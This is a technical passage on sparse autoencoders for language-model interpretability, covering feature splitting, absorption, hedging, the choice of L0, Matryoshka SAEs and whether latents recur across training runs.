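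A small dictionary is more practical for a first overview of what a layer represents. A person can read a few thousand descriptions, and one latent for base64 is more helpful at this stage than dozens. Bricken and colleagues suggest starting with coarse latents and moving to finer ones only where the details matter.

Finding a specific rare concept requires more latents. By Templeton and colleagues' rule, a concept that occurs once in a million tokens needs about a million live latents to have a 50% chance of being covered. For a narrow subject, a specialised SAE like those O'Neill and colleagues trained on medical text may take less compute.

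Splitting does the most harm when an analyst wants to monitor or suppress a broad property. A monitor that tracks only the letter latent in the 4,096-latent SAE would miss much of the base64 text, and suppressing that latent would leave the other two active. The analyst can use a smaller dictionary or treat all the related latents as a group, and should then measure how many known examples of the property activate none of the chosen latents.

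Larger dictionaries usually preserve the model's behaviour better, with diminishing returns. Across the eight GPT-2 SAEs, a 128-fold increase in size raised loss recovered from 91.5% to 98.0%, but the last doubling added only 0.2 percentage points. A larger dictionary is worth using only if the gain justifies the work of interpreting the extra latents.

Each comparison should use SAEs with similar L0 and examples that were not used to select the latents. If the differences in performance between several sizes are no larger than the variation between training runs, the smallest is usually the best choice because it leaves fewer feature fragments to label and regroup.

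## Absorption and merging: when one latent carries several features

Feature splitting breaks a general latent into narrower ones, whose labels can still be accurate. Sometimes the general latent survives but its label is wrong. The latent may fail to activate on some of the cases its label covers, which is called feature absorption. Or it may contain part of a second feature, which happens when the dictionary is too small or L0 is too low. Variance explained does not reveal either problem, and can even be higher because of them.

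### Why sparsity creates blind spots

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "snake" as directions $s$ and $k$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. Both are present on the word "snake", so its activation is $s + k$. On other words that start with S, ignoring everything else about them, the activation is $s$. Two dictionaries reconstruct all of these words exactly:

| Decoder directions | Latents active on "snake" | Sum of latent values on "snake" | Squared error |
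|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ and $k$ | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| $s$ and $(s+k)/\sqrt2$ | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

Both dictionaries explain 100% of the variance, and splicing in either reconstruction leaves the model's loss unchanged. The sparsity penalty is lower for the dictionary with the combined direction, whether it counts active latents or adds up their values. In that dictionary, the "starts with S" latent must not activate on "snake". Encoder weights of $s - k$ give 1 on other S words and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "snake". An analyst reading the text that activates this latent would see only words starting with S and would have no reason to doubt the label.

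Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem and proved that the penalty rewards it whenever a specific feature occurs only together with a general one. Let $p_{11}$ be the probability that both occur and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general feature $f_1$ does. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption. The general latent's encoder is $f_1 - \delta f_2$, and the specific latent's decoder direction is $f_2 + \delta f_1$. The reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$, while the expected sum of latent values is

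$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

which falls steadily as absorption increases. At full absorption, the sum on "snake" is 1 in this proof and 1.41 in the table, because the proof doesn't rescale the specific latent's direction to length 1. With rescaling, the sum is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This also falls all the way from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$, so the conclusion holds.

Training an SAE on artificial activations with four perpendicular features produced the same pattern. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the first feature's latent absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general latent stopped firing when both were present.

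Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the strength of the general feature, its latent was still weakly active alongside the specific one. The general latent's value was 0.22 when the feature's true strength was 1.00, 0.12 at 0.90 and zero at 0.75. The specific latent supplied about 0.78 of the general feature, so the general latent added only what was missing. An analyst who measured the general feature's strength by the general latent alone would badly underestimate it on these inputs. Some absorption also occurred when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, so absorption doesn't require a strict hierarchy.

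### The first-letter experiment

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using words' first letters, because they knew the correct answer for every token. They gave the model short prompts that named the first letters of a few words and then asked for the first letter of another. From the activations on that last word, they trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier that reads one direction of the activation. They then found the Gemma Scope latent whose encoder direction was closest to each probe's direction.

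No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with a low L0, letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, so they were rarely active on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. At high L0 this reversed. On a score that combines precision and recall, the best letter latents came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, though this varied considerably by letter.

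One latent at layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A latent for variants of "short" activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first latent's, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the S direction. Zeroing it reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than zeroing any other latent did. Once the researchers had removed the S direction from it, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the "short" latent's S component to spell the word.

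They turned this case into a general test:

1. Find the latents that together identify the letter. Start with the best one and add another only if it raises the classification score by more than 0.03, so that ordinary splitting doesn't count as absorption.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much zeroing each active latent would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the other letters.
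4. Count an absorption if the latent with the largest effect exceeds the next by at least 1.0 and has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe.

The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classifies correctly. The cosine condition excludes little, since about one in nine random directions in 2,304 dimensions would meet it, so most of the evidence comes from the effect of zeroing the latent. The test probably undercounts absorption because it does not detect partial absorption or cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to another token.

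Every SAE tested showed absorption, including hundreds of released ones and others trained for the study on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption rates were higher in SAEs with larger dictionaries and in those with lower L0. On a later version of the test, a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40 had a rate of 0.49, meaning that specific latents fired in place of the general one on roughly half of the words.

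He et al. (2026) found that, at the same L0, their SAEs for attention outputs in Qwen3-1.7B preserved the model's performance less consistently with about 65,000 latents than with 16,000. They suggested that splitting and absorption might explain this, but didn't test it. Absorption alone seems an unlikely cause, because in the "snake" example it leaves the reconstruction exact and frees an active latent for something else.

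### Using a latent as a detector

Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent to detect a property such as deception or bias. The latent misses examples systematically, and these tend to be specific cases common enough to have their own latents. A detector for text about weapons might therefore miss passages about the best-known weapon. Checking the passages that activate the latent measures only its precision. Finding the missed cases requires counting the labelled examples that fail to activate it, as with split latents, in text that covers many specific cases.

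Suppressing the general latent doesn't remove the general feature in cases where a specific latent has absorbed it, because the specific latent still passes the feature's direction to the model. Strengthening a specific latent also adds the general feature. A circuit may also include many more latents than expected if a different latent absorbs the feature in each case.

The reconstruction still contains the information, since its component along $s$ is 1 on every S word, including "snake". But measuring that component means applying a linear probe to the SAE's output, and an analyst with enough labelled examples to find $s$ could apply the same probe to the original activation.

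### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary reduces absorption because it has fewer specific latents. However, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found that it causes latents to merge correlated features. If two such features have to share one latent, squared error is lowest when the latent's direction is a blend of both.

Take a general feature $g$ that occurs alone on 30% of tokens and together with a specific feature $h$ on another 10%. Both have length 1 and are at right angles, and the SAE has one latent and no constant vector. If the latent points at an angle $\theta$ from $g$ towards $h$, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$ when only $g$ is present and $1 - \sin 2\theta$ when both are. The average over all tokens is

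$$E(\theta) = 0.3\,\sin^2\theta + 0.1\,(1 - \sin 2\theta)$$

A latent that represents $g$ correctly has $\theta = 0$ and an error of 0.100. The error is lowest, at 0.070, when $\theta$ is about 17 degrees. The best latent for reconstruction therefore has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with $g$ and 0.29 with $h$. Penalising the number of active latents doesn't discourage this tilt, because the tilted latent is active on exactly the same tokens as the correct one.

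Features that merely tend to occur together also blend, though a strong enough L1 penalty prevented this in one artificial test. Features that tend not to occur together blend with a negative sign. The SAE's constant vector supplies the average amount of any feature without a latent. If $h$ has no latent and is rarer than average when $g$ is present, this amount is too large, and the latent for $g$ lowers the error by subtracting some of $h$. In these tests, an SAE with two latents recovered both features, so the blending came from having too few latents.

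To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to trained SAEs, then trained each extended SAE and an unextended copy on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent contained part of a feature that now has its own latent, its decoder direction should lose that part. They therefore compared the old latents' decoder directions in the two versions, measured how much of the difference lay in the space spanned by the new latents, and subtracted the same measurement for 64 random directions.

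On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was far higher for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than for larger ones, but it never reached zero, even with 65,536 latents. The steep increase in small dictionaries is better evidence of hedging than the values for the largest ones, which are hard to interpret because random directions are a lenient baseline, as they were in Gurnee's test of SAE errors. New latents and changes to old ones both tend to lie in the directions where activations vary most, so they would overlap more than random directions do even without hedging.

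For example, a single latent added to an existing set of 8,192 responded to links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly in such links.

### When L0 is too low

Latents can blend features even when the dictionary has room for all of them. *Feature Hedging* found that L0 had only a small effect compared with dictionary size, but *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that nearly every latent becomes a mixture when L0 is below the number of features present.

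One example has two perpendicular features and two latents, only one of which may be active at a time. The first feature, $f_1$, occurs alone on 40% of tokens, and both features occur together on another 40%. The correct dictionary has an average squared error of 0.4, while tilting one latent towards the other feature reduces it to 0.154. But the second feature never occurs alone, so a dictionary with $f_1$ and the normalised sum of the two features would have no error, which is the absorption solution from the "snake" example.

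The effect of L0 is easier to see if each feature also occurs alone. Suppose each does so on 15% of tokens and both occur together on 10%. The correct dictionary omits one feature whenever both are present, for an average error of 0.10. Tilting $f_1$'s latent to $(2f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt5$ leaves a squared error of 0.2 both when $f_1$ is alone and when both are present:

$$0.15 \times 0.2 + 0.10 \times 0.2 = 0.05$$

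The mixed latent halves the error. Its cosine similarity with $f_1$ is 0.89, so it would count as a match under the usual threshold of 0.7.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove, for a simplified SAE, that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when L0 is too low, so training moves away from it. In an artificial test with two features active on average, they started an SAE from the correct dictionary and set L0 to 1.8. Latents for features correlated with another feature soon contained part of that other feature.

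In a larger test, the activations had 50 features, with 11 active on average. At an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the features. At an L0 of 5, all its latents were mixtures of features, yet its squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures, but many latents were still correct. Plotting variance explained against L0 fairly compares how well methods reconstruct activations, but below the true L0, the correct dictionary would score worse than one made of mixtures.

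The true L0 of a language model is unknown, so the researchers looked for signs of mixing in the decoder. If many latents contain part of the same feature, their directions overlap more. For a dictionary of $M$ latents with decoder directions $d_i$, they average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs:

$$c_{dec} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|$$

Two otherwise perpendicular latents that each have a component of 0.3 along a shared feature have a cosine similarity of $0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$, several times the value for random directions. The method is to train SAEs of one size at several L0 values and look for the L0 below which $c_{dec}$ rises sharply. On artificial data, $c_{dec}$ was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, with 32,768 latents, the sharp rise began below an L0 of about 200. Performance on more than 100 sparse probing tasks also peaked near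 that L0. Most of the released SAEs checked had an L0 below 100.

The method is better at ruling out L0 values that are too low than at finding the best one. At layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B, $c_{dec}$ stayed almost flat over a wide range of L0 values. There may be no single correct L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. The best L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. For an SAE with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, the best L0 was 7.6, because the dictionary could represent only about half of the features. Feature splitting also produces overlapping directions, so $c_{dec}$ shouldn't be used to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

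An L0 of 200 is well above the 25–100 that gave the cleanest letter latents in Gemma Scope. The letter test measures how well one latent detects one kind of property, while the layer 12 probing test uses 16 latents together across many properties. Someone who needs a single readable latent may still prefer a lower L0, but should check the result against labelled examples.

Starting training with L0 too high and lowering it gradually can avoid some of the damage. On the 50-feature data, this still led to the correct features, while starting too low left many latents still mixing features after L0 reached the right value. JumpReLU may also be safer than BatchTopK when L0 is too high. Its probing performance fell less, probably because each latent has its own threshold.

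### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, divided 65,536 latents into nested dictionaries. The smallest contains the first 2,048 latents, the next contains the first 6,144, and so on up to the full set. Each must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and training adds up their squared errors:

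$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of sizes and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The full loss also has a term that revives dead latents.)

In the "snake" example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "snake" latent. If the S latent is inactive on "snake", the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If the S latent is active, the error is 1. The full dictionary can reconstruct the word exactly either way, so absorption now adds 1 to the total squared error every time "snake" occurs.

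On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the results with an average of 40 active latents were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Replacing the activations with the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions harmed the model's predictions about as much as using the BatchTopK SAE's, at least at higher L0. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female names activated on "Lily" too.

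The first-letter test may overstate how much Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption in general. Letters are common properties, so their latents are probably in the smallest dictionary, where the protection is strongest. If a rare general feature and its specific cases all fall among the last 35,000 latents, no smaller dictionary has to reconstruct the general feature without the latents for the specific cases, and absorption improves sparsity as much as in an ordinary SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also assumes that the design doesn't fully solve these problems.

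The design also makes hedging worse, because the inner dictionaries are small SAEs. In the "snake" example, the smallest dictionary has no "snake" latent, so tilting the S latent towards $k$ lowers that dictionary's error. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from a general latent's encoder, while hedging adds it, so a suitable balance could cancel the two effects.

Chanin and colleagues gave each nested dictionary's error its own weight. With one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary gave nearly perfect latents. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them. The best weight still absorbed the rarest feature and blended in some of the most common one.

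One variant of the Matryoshka SAE, tested on Gemma 2 2B, weighted each dictionary's error at 0.75 times that of the next larger one, so the smallest of five had a weight of about 0.32. This variant did better on sparse probing and splitting than either a standard Matryoshka SAE or an ordinary SAE, while absorption stayed low.

The 2026 evidence is less favourable to Matryoshka SAEs as a general solution. In the synthetic test by Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs recovered far fewer features than TopK SAEs. The features were independent, so the Matryoshka design had no hierarchy to preserve, but the result shows that low absorption doesn't guarantee a correct dictionary. A Matryoshka SAE is still a sensible first choice for an analyst who needs to detect a broad, common property, provided they test its recall.

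### Symptoms of splitting, absorption and hedging

Diagnosis starts with a set of examples labelled for one property, a linear probe trained on them, and the latents that best match the probe. No single row of the table is enough for a diagnosis, because an SAE can have all three faults at once, and a latent's encoder and decoder can differ for reasons other than absorption.

| What to check | Splitting | Absorption | Hedging |
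|---|---|---|---|
| Response to labelled examples | Each latent covers one part of the property, and together they cover most of it | A general latent covers most examples but is silent or unusually weak on specific ones | The latent covers the property but its value also shifts with a correlated one |
| Other latents | Several have a clear share of the property | A latent for the specific case is active where the general one is silent | The correlated property often has no latent of its own |
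| Encoder and decoder | Both point to the same narrower property | The general latent's encoder subtracts the specific feature, and the specific latent's decoder adds the general one | Both contain the second feature, with the same sign |
| Effect of a larger dictionary | More fragments | More gaps | Less blending, unless L0 is too low |
| Effect of a lower L0 | More fragments | More gaps | More blending, and a sharp rise in $c_{dec}$ once L0 is too low |
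| Most direct test | Adding a second latent to the classifier clearly improves it | On examples the general latent misses, zeroing one specific latent removes the property's effect on the output | After adding latents and training further, old decoder directions lose the parts that the new latents represent |

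## Repeating the training run: which latents come back

An analyst can look for splitting, absorption and hedging in a single SAE, but needs at least two SAEs to find out whether the latents depend on the random weights that training starts from. If a run from different weights produces a different dictionary, an interpretation of one latent may describe something that appeared only by chance in that run.

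### Matching latents between runs

The analyst first trains several SAEs on the same activations with the same settings but different random seeds. A seed can control the starting weights, the order of the training data or both, so a report should state which varied. Latents have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one SAE may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. The analyst must then pair latents across SAEs, usually by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions.

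Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in SAE A with the most similar latent in SAE B, so several latents in A can have the same partner. Hungarian matching, named after the algorithm that computes it, gives every latent its own partner and chooses the pairs so that their cosines add up to the largest possible total. With nearest neighbours and a threshold $\tau$, the sharing rate of $M$ latents is

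$$\frac{1}{M}\,\#\Big\{\,i : \max_j \cos\big(d_i^A, d_j^B\big) \ge \tau \Big\}$$

Take two SAEs with four latents each and these cosines between their decoder directions:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| A2 | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| A4 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

A2 and A3 both have B2 as their nearest neighbour. Hungarian matching pairs A2 with B2, so A3 is matched with B3, with which it has a cosine similarity of 0.30.

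| Threshold | Sharing rate, nearest neighbour | Sharing rate, Hungarian |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 25% | 25% |

On real SAEs the choice of matching rule matters much less than it does here, because most latents get their nearest neighbour under either rule. The threshold and the exact definition of a match still matter. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures: the average best cosine, the share of latents whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also pass a similar test on their encoder directions. It ignores the sign of the cosine, so two opposite directions count as a match, which is generous because such latents change the activation in opposite ways.

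### Why one team found 30% and another 75%

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used a strict definition of a shared latent. They ran Hungarian matching on the decoder directions and again on the encoder directions, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each matching. Two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared 30% of their latents. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on an MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42%, although both had seen the same eight billion tokens in the same order.

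Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of latents without a match. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in an average run had no match in any of the other eight. The sharing rate was lower for larger dictionaries and for more active latents, and higher after longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more latents than TopK SAEs.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to definite articles and similar words in legal text, and predictions of its activity based on its description scored 0.91 out of 1. The latent that the algorithm paired it with in the other run responded to punctuation and short connecting words. So a single run probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

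In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the latent's own. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

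The larger number of runs doesn't explain the higher figure. Averaging the reappearance rate over latents gives the same result as averaging the sharing rate over runs, because both count the same matches. The matching rule doesn't explain it either, since Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly identical matches with the Hungarian algorithm. Paulo and Belrose's extra condition on the encoder can only lower their figure, and their Llama SAEs had eight times as many latents.

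*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* helps to separate the remaining causes, because Delisle and Tan also matched decoder directions by nearest neighbour at 0.7. With 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, the sharing rate was 66%, so a large model doesn't necessarily mean a low rate. On GPT-2 the rate was only 47%, even though the dictionary had just 3,072 latents. A likely reason for the difference is that Delisle and Tan trained on five million tokens and Gerasimov and colleagues on a billion.

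Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE designs on GPT-2:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in at most 5% of runs | Latents in at least 95% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |

ReLU SAEs were more stable even when they explained a similar amount of variance, though they needed almost three times as many active latents to match the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32. The ranking of the designs didn't change when the researchers moved the threshold. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, cite a study by Song and colleagues that found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones. Dead latents may explain part of the conflict. They receive little training, so they may stay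 near their random starting directions. This would lower the sharing rate of any design with many dead latents, unless the researchers exclude them.

### Unstable latents in a stable subspace

Removing the unstable latents does little damage. Gerasimov and colleagues zeroed random samples of stable and unstable latents and measured variance explained and prediction loss. They zeroed four times as many unstable latents because these were active on fewer tokens, 0.18% on average against 0.44% for stable ones. Zeroing the stable latents still worsened both measures far more. The unstable latents also tended to respond to the form of the text. Substrings were mentioned in 39% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11% for stable latents.

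A latent can fail to recur even when every run represents the same information. The three colour directions lie in one plane, 120 degrees apart. Suppose a second run learns three directions in the same plane, each rotated by 60 degrees. Either set can express any point in the plane exactly with at most two active latents. But the highest cosine between the sets is 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the sharing rate is 0%. The same can happen with curved families of features, because an SAE can place its latents at many positions along the curve.

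Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with synthetic data. They placed 80 features in general directions in a 32-dimensional space and confined another 20 to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experimenters had put those 20 features in the data, so a latent's failure to recur doesn't show that it represents no real feature.

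In GPT-2, the leading directions among one run's unstable latents described another run's unstable latents about as well as those of the first run. Much of this overlap would be expected by chance, because the unstable latents occupy about 60% of the 768 dimensions by Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, and two random subspaces of that size would overlap by about 60%. Better evidence comes from a classifier trained to recognise unstable latents from their decoder directions in one run, which did almost as well on another. Instability therefore affects particular regions of activation space, although, as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises in the same way.

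### Important latents that don't recur

Delisle and Tan found an apparent counterexample. They ranked latents by importance, defined as the increase in the model's prediction loss when a latent is set to zero in the SAE's reconstruction. On GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Four other models in which massive activations make PC1 dominant gave similar results. In Gemma 2 2B, where PC1 is weaker, 87% of the top 50 had a match.

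The cause is that several latents can share the work of rebuilding PC1. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction and $u$ a direction at right angles to it, and take two latents with the decoder directions

$$d_+ = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_- = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u$$

If an activation has a PC1 component of $10v$, both latents can take the value 10. Their $u$ parts cancel, and the sum is $10v$. Nothing in TopK training favors one choice of $u$ over another, so a second run may replace $u$ with a direction at right angles to both $u$ and $v$. Its latents then have a cosine of 0.25 with those of the first run. Delisle and Tan call such latents tiles. They found 38–106 in each model, about 1% of the live latents, and at most 2.6% of them recurred.

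Zeroing $d_+$ removes $5v + 8.7u$ from the reconstruction. This gives a squared error of 100, with 25 along PC1 and 75 along $u$, where the original activation had no component. Zeroing both tiles also gives a squared error of 100, but all of it lies along PC1. Zeroing one tile therefore damages the model largely because the other tile's $u$ component is no longer cancelled. Delisle and Tan tested this in four of the affected models by removing only the part of each top latent's contribution that lay outside PC1. Loss rose by 88–100% as much as it had when they zeroed the whole latent. A large effect from zeroing a latent is thus weak evidence that the model uses that latent's direction.

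Tiles fit the pattern that Gerasimov and colleagues described, because PC1 recurs in every run while the latents that reconstruct it change. There are too few tiles to determine the result for the whole dictionary, where Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence. Tiles may have been even rarer in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs, which explained 89% of the variance on GPT-2. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.6%, which suggests that outlier tokens had more weight in their data.

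Part of the counterexample also depends on zeroing the latents. In another test, Delisle and Tan instead replaced each latent's active values with other values the same latent takes when active. When they ranked latents this way, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 recurred without any change to the SAE. In Pythia-1.4B, the figure was still only 27.5%.

### Three ways to deal with tiles

An L1 penalty discourages tiling. In the example, the two tiles have values that add up to 20, while a single latent along PC1 would need only 10. When Delisle and Tan added a penalty of this kind to TopK training on GPT-2, the sharing rate of the top 50 latents rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and L0 and content FVU changed by less than 1%. This effect probably explains some of the stability of ReLU SAEs, whose top 50 latents recurred at rates of 95–100% in all eight models tested.

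With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from about 65 to 1,307 per run, so a single latent along PC1 had not simply replaced the tiles. These partly aligned latents still made up 73% of the top 50, and most of them now recurred. The penalty apparently led different runs to divide up PC1 in similar ways.

For an existing SAE, the easiest fix is to drop PC1-aligned latents from the importance ranking. Delisle and Tan excluded every latent whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which removed less than 4% of the live latents in every model. The new top 50 latents were less influential. On GPT-2, zeroing one raised the loss by 0.013 nats on average, compared with 0.097 for the original top 50.

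The third method, PC1 bypass, requires a new SAE. It subtracts the PC1 component from each activation before the activation enters the SAE, then adds the component back to the reconstruction so that the language model still receives it. The table gives sharing rates in per cent.

| Model | Top 50, standard | Top 50, PC1-aligned latents dropped | Top 50, bypass | All live latents, standard | All live latents, bypass |
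|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 46.6 | 44.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 62.9 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 | 66.2 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 | 47.8 | 61.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 58.1 | 62.1 |

Across the affected models, bypass raised top-50 sharing to between 73% and 99.5%. It also lowered content error in every model, by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by at most 4.9% in the others. In three of the models, a standard SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents to rebuild PC1 on tokens with massive activations. Bypass frees those latents for other information. The comparison slightly favours bypass because it has the PC1 coefficient in addition to 64 latents. With 63 latents plus that coefficient, bypass kept nearly all of its advantage on Qwen-2.5-7B and 68–80% of it on three other models.

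Bypass corrects the top of the importance ranking, but the last two columns show that it changed the sharing rate of the whole dictionary by only a few points in either direction, except in Qwen-2.5-7B. A third or more of the live latents still have no match in another run.

A better ranking also did little to make the latents useful for changing behaviour. Delisle and Tan tried to use five latents from the top 50 to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" when the subject changed, without switching it when a different noun changed. Dropping the PC1-aligned latents from the ranking raised the success rate from 0% to 9% on GPT-2 and from 0% to 32% on Pythia-1.4B.

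### More data helps reconstruction first

Longer training increased sharing in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and matched each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. "Same partner" in the table means that the encoder and decoder matchings picked the same latent in the reference. A strict match also requires both cosines to exceed 0.7, as in Paulo and Belrose's definition.

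| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, strict match | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction settled much earlier than the latents' directions. After 5 million tokens, one ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents recovered 99.3% of the loss, compared with 99.5% for its reference. The zeroed baseline makes these scores look closer than they are, since the SAE's shortfall of 0.7 points is about 40% larger than the reference's 0.5. Even so, an SAE can come close to its final reconstruction quality when hardly any of its latents have reached their final directions.

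These figures compare SAEs trained on less data with a reference SAE, so a low match may mean only that the shorter training stopped before reaching the same dictionary. The SAEs may also have had the same starting weights. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same index in both SAEs, which would be extremely unlikely if the SAEs had started independently. Some of the agreement on partners may therefore come from shared starting weights. One of those pairs matches a latent for the word "average" with a latent for mathematical formatting, so an agreed partner is weak evidence that two latents have the same meaning.

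More data can't remove all seed dependence. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will eventually learn the same dictionary as one trained on all of it. They assume, among other things, that training finds the best solution and that there is only one best dictionary. PC1 tiling violates the second assumption however much data there is. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment on GPT-2, the share of latents that appeared in at most 5% of runs fell early in training but levelled off at about 8% by ten billion tokens.

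### Training for repeatable dictionaries

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposed making dictionaries more stable by requiring each decoder direction to be a weighted average of a fixed set of points, usually the centres that K-means finds in the activations. A relaxed version allows small departures from these averages. In experiments on vision models, dictionaries trained this way were much more alike across runs than those of ordinary SAEs.

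Brzozowski and Chung object that the archetypal dictionaries were identical before training began. Every archetypal run started its decoder at the same K-means centres, whereas the ordinary SAEs had different random starts. *Ablating Archetypes* distinguishes stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilisation, in which runs that start apart move closer together. With random starts on Pythia-160M, archetypal SAEs ended at an average cosine distance of about 0.35 after 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK SAEs ended at about 0.17, so in this setting the archetypal constraint slowed convergence.

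The objection convincingly explains the reported stability, but evidence from one language model can't rule out that the constraint sometimes helps. The objection also applies beyond archetypal SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so matches between SAEs for neighbouring layers may partly result from that shared seed.

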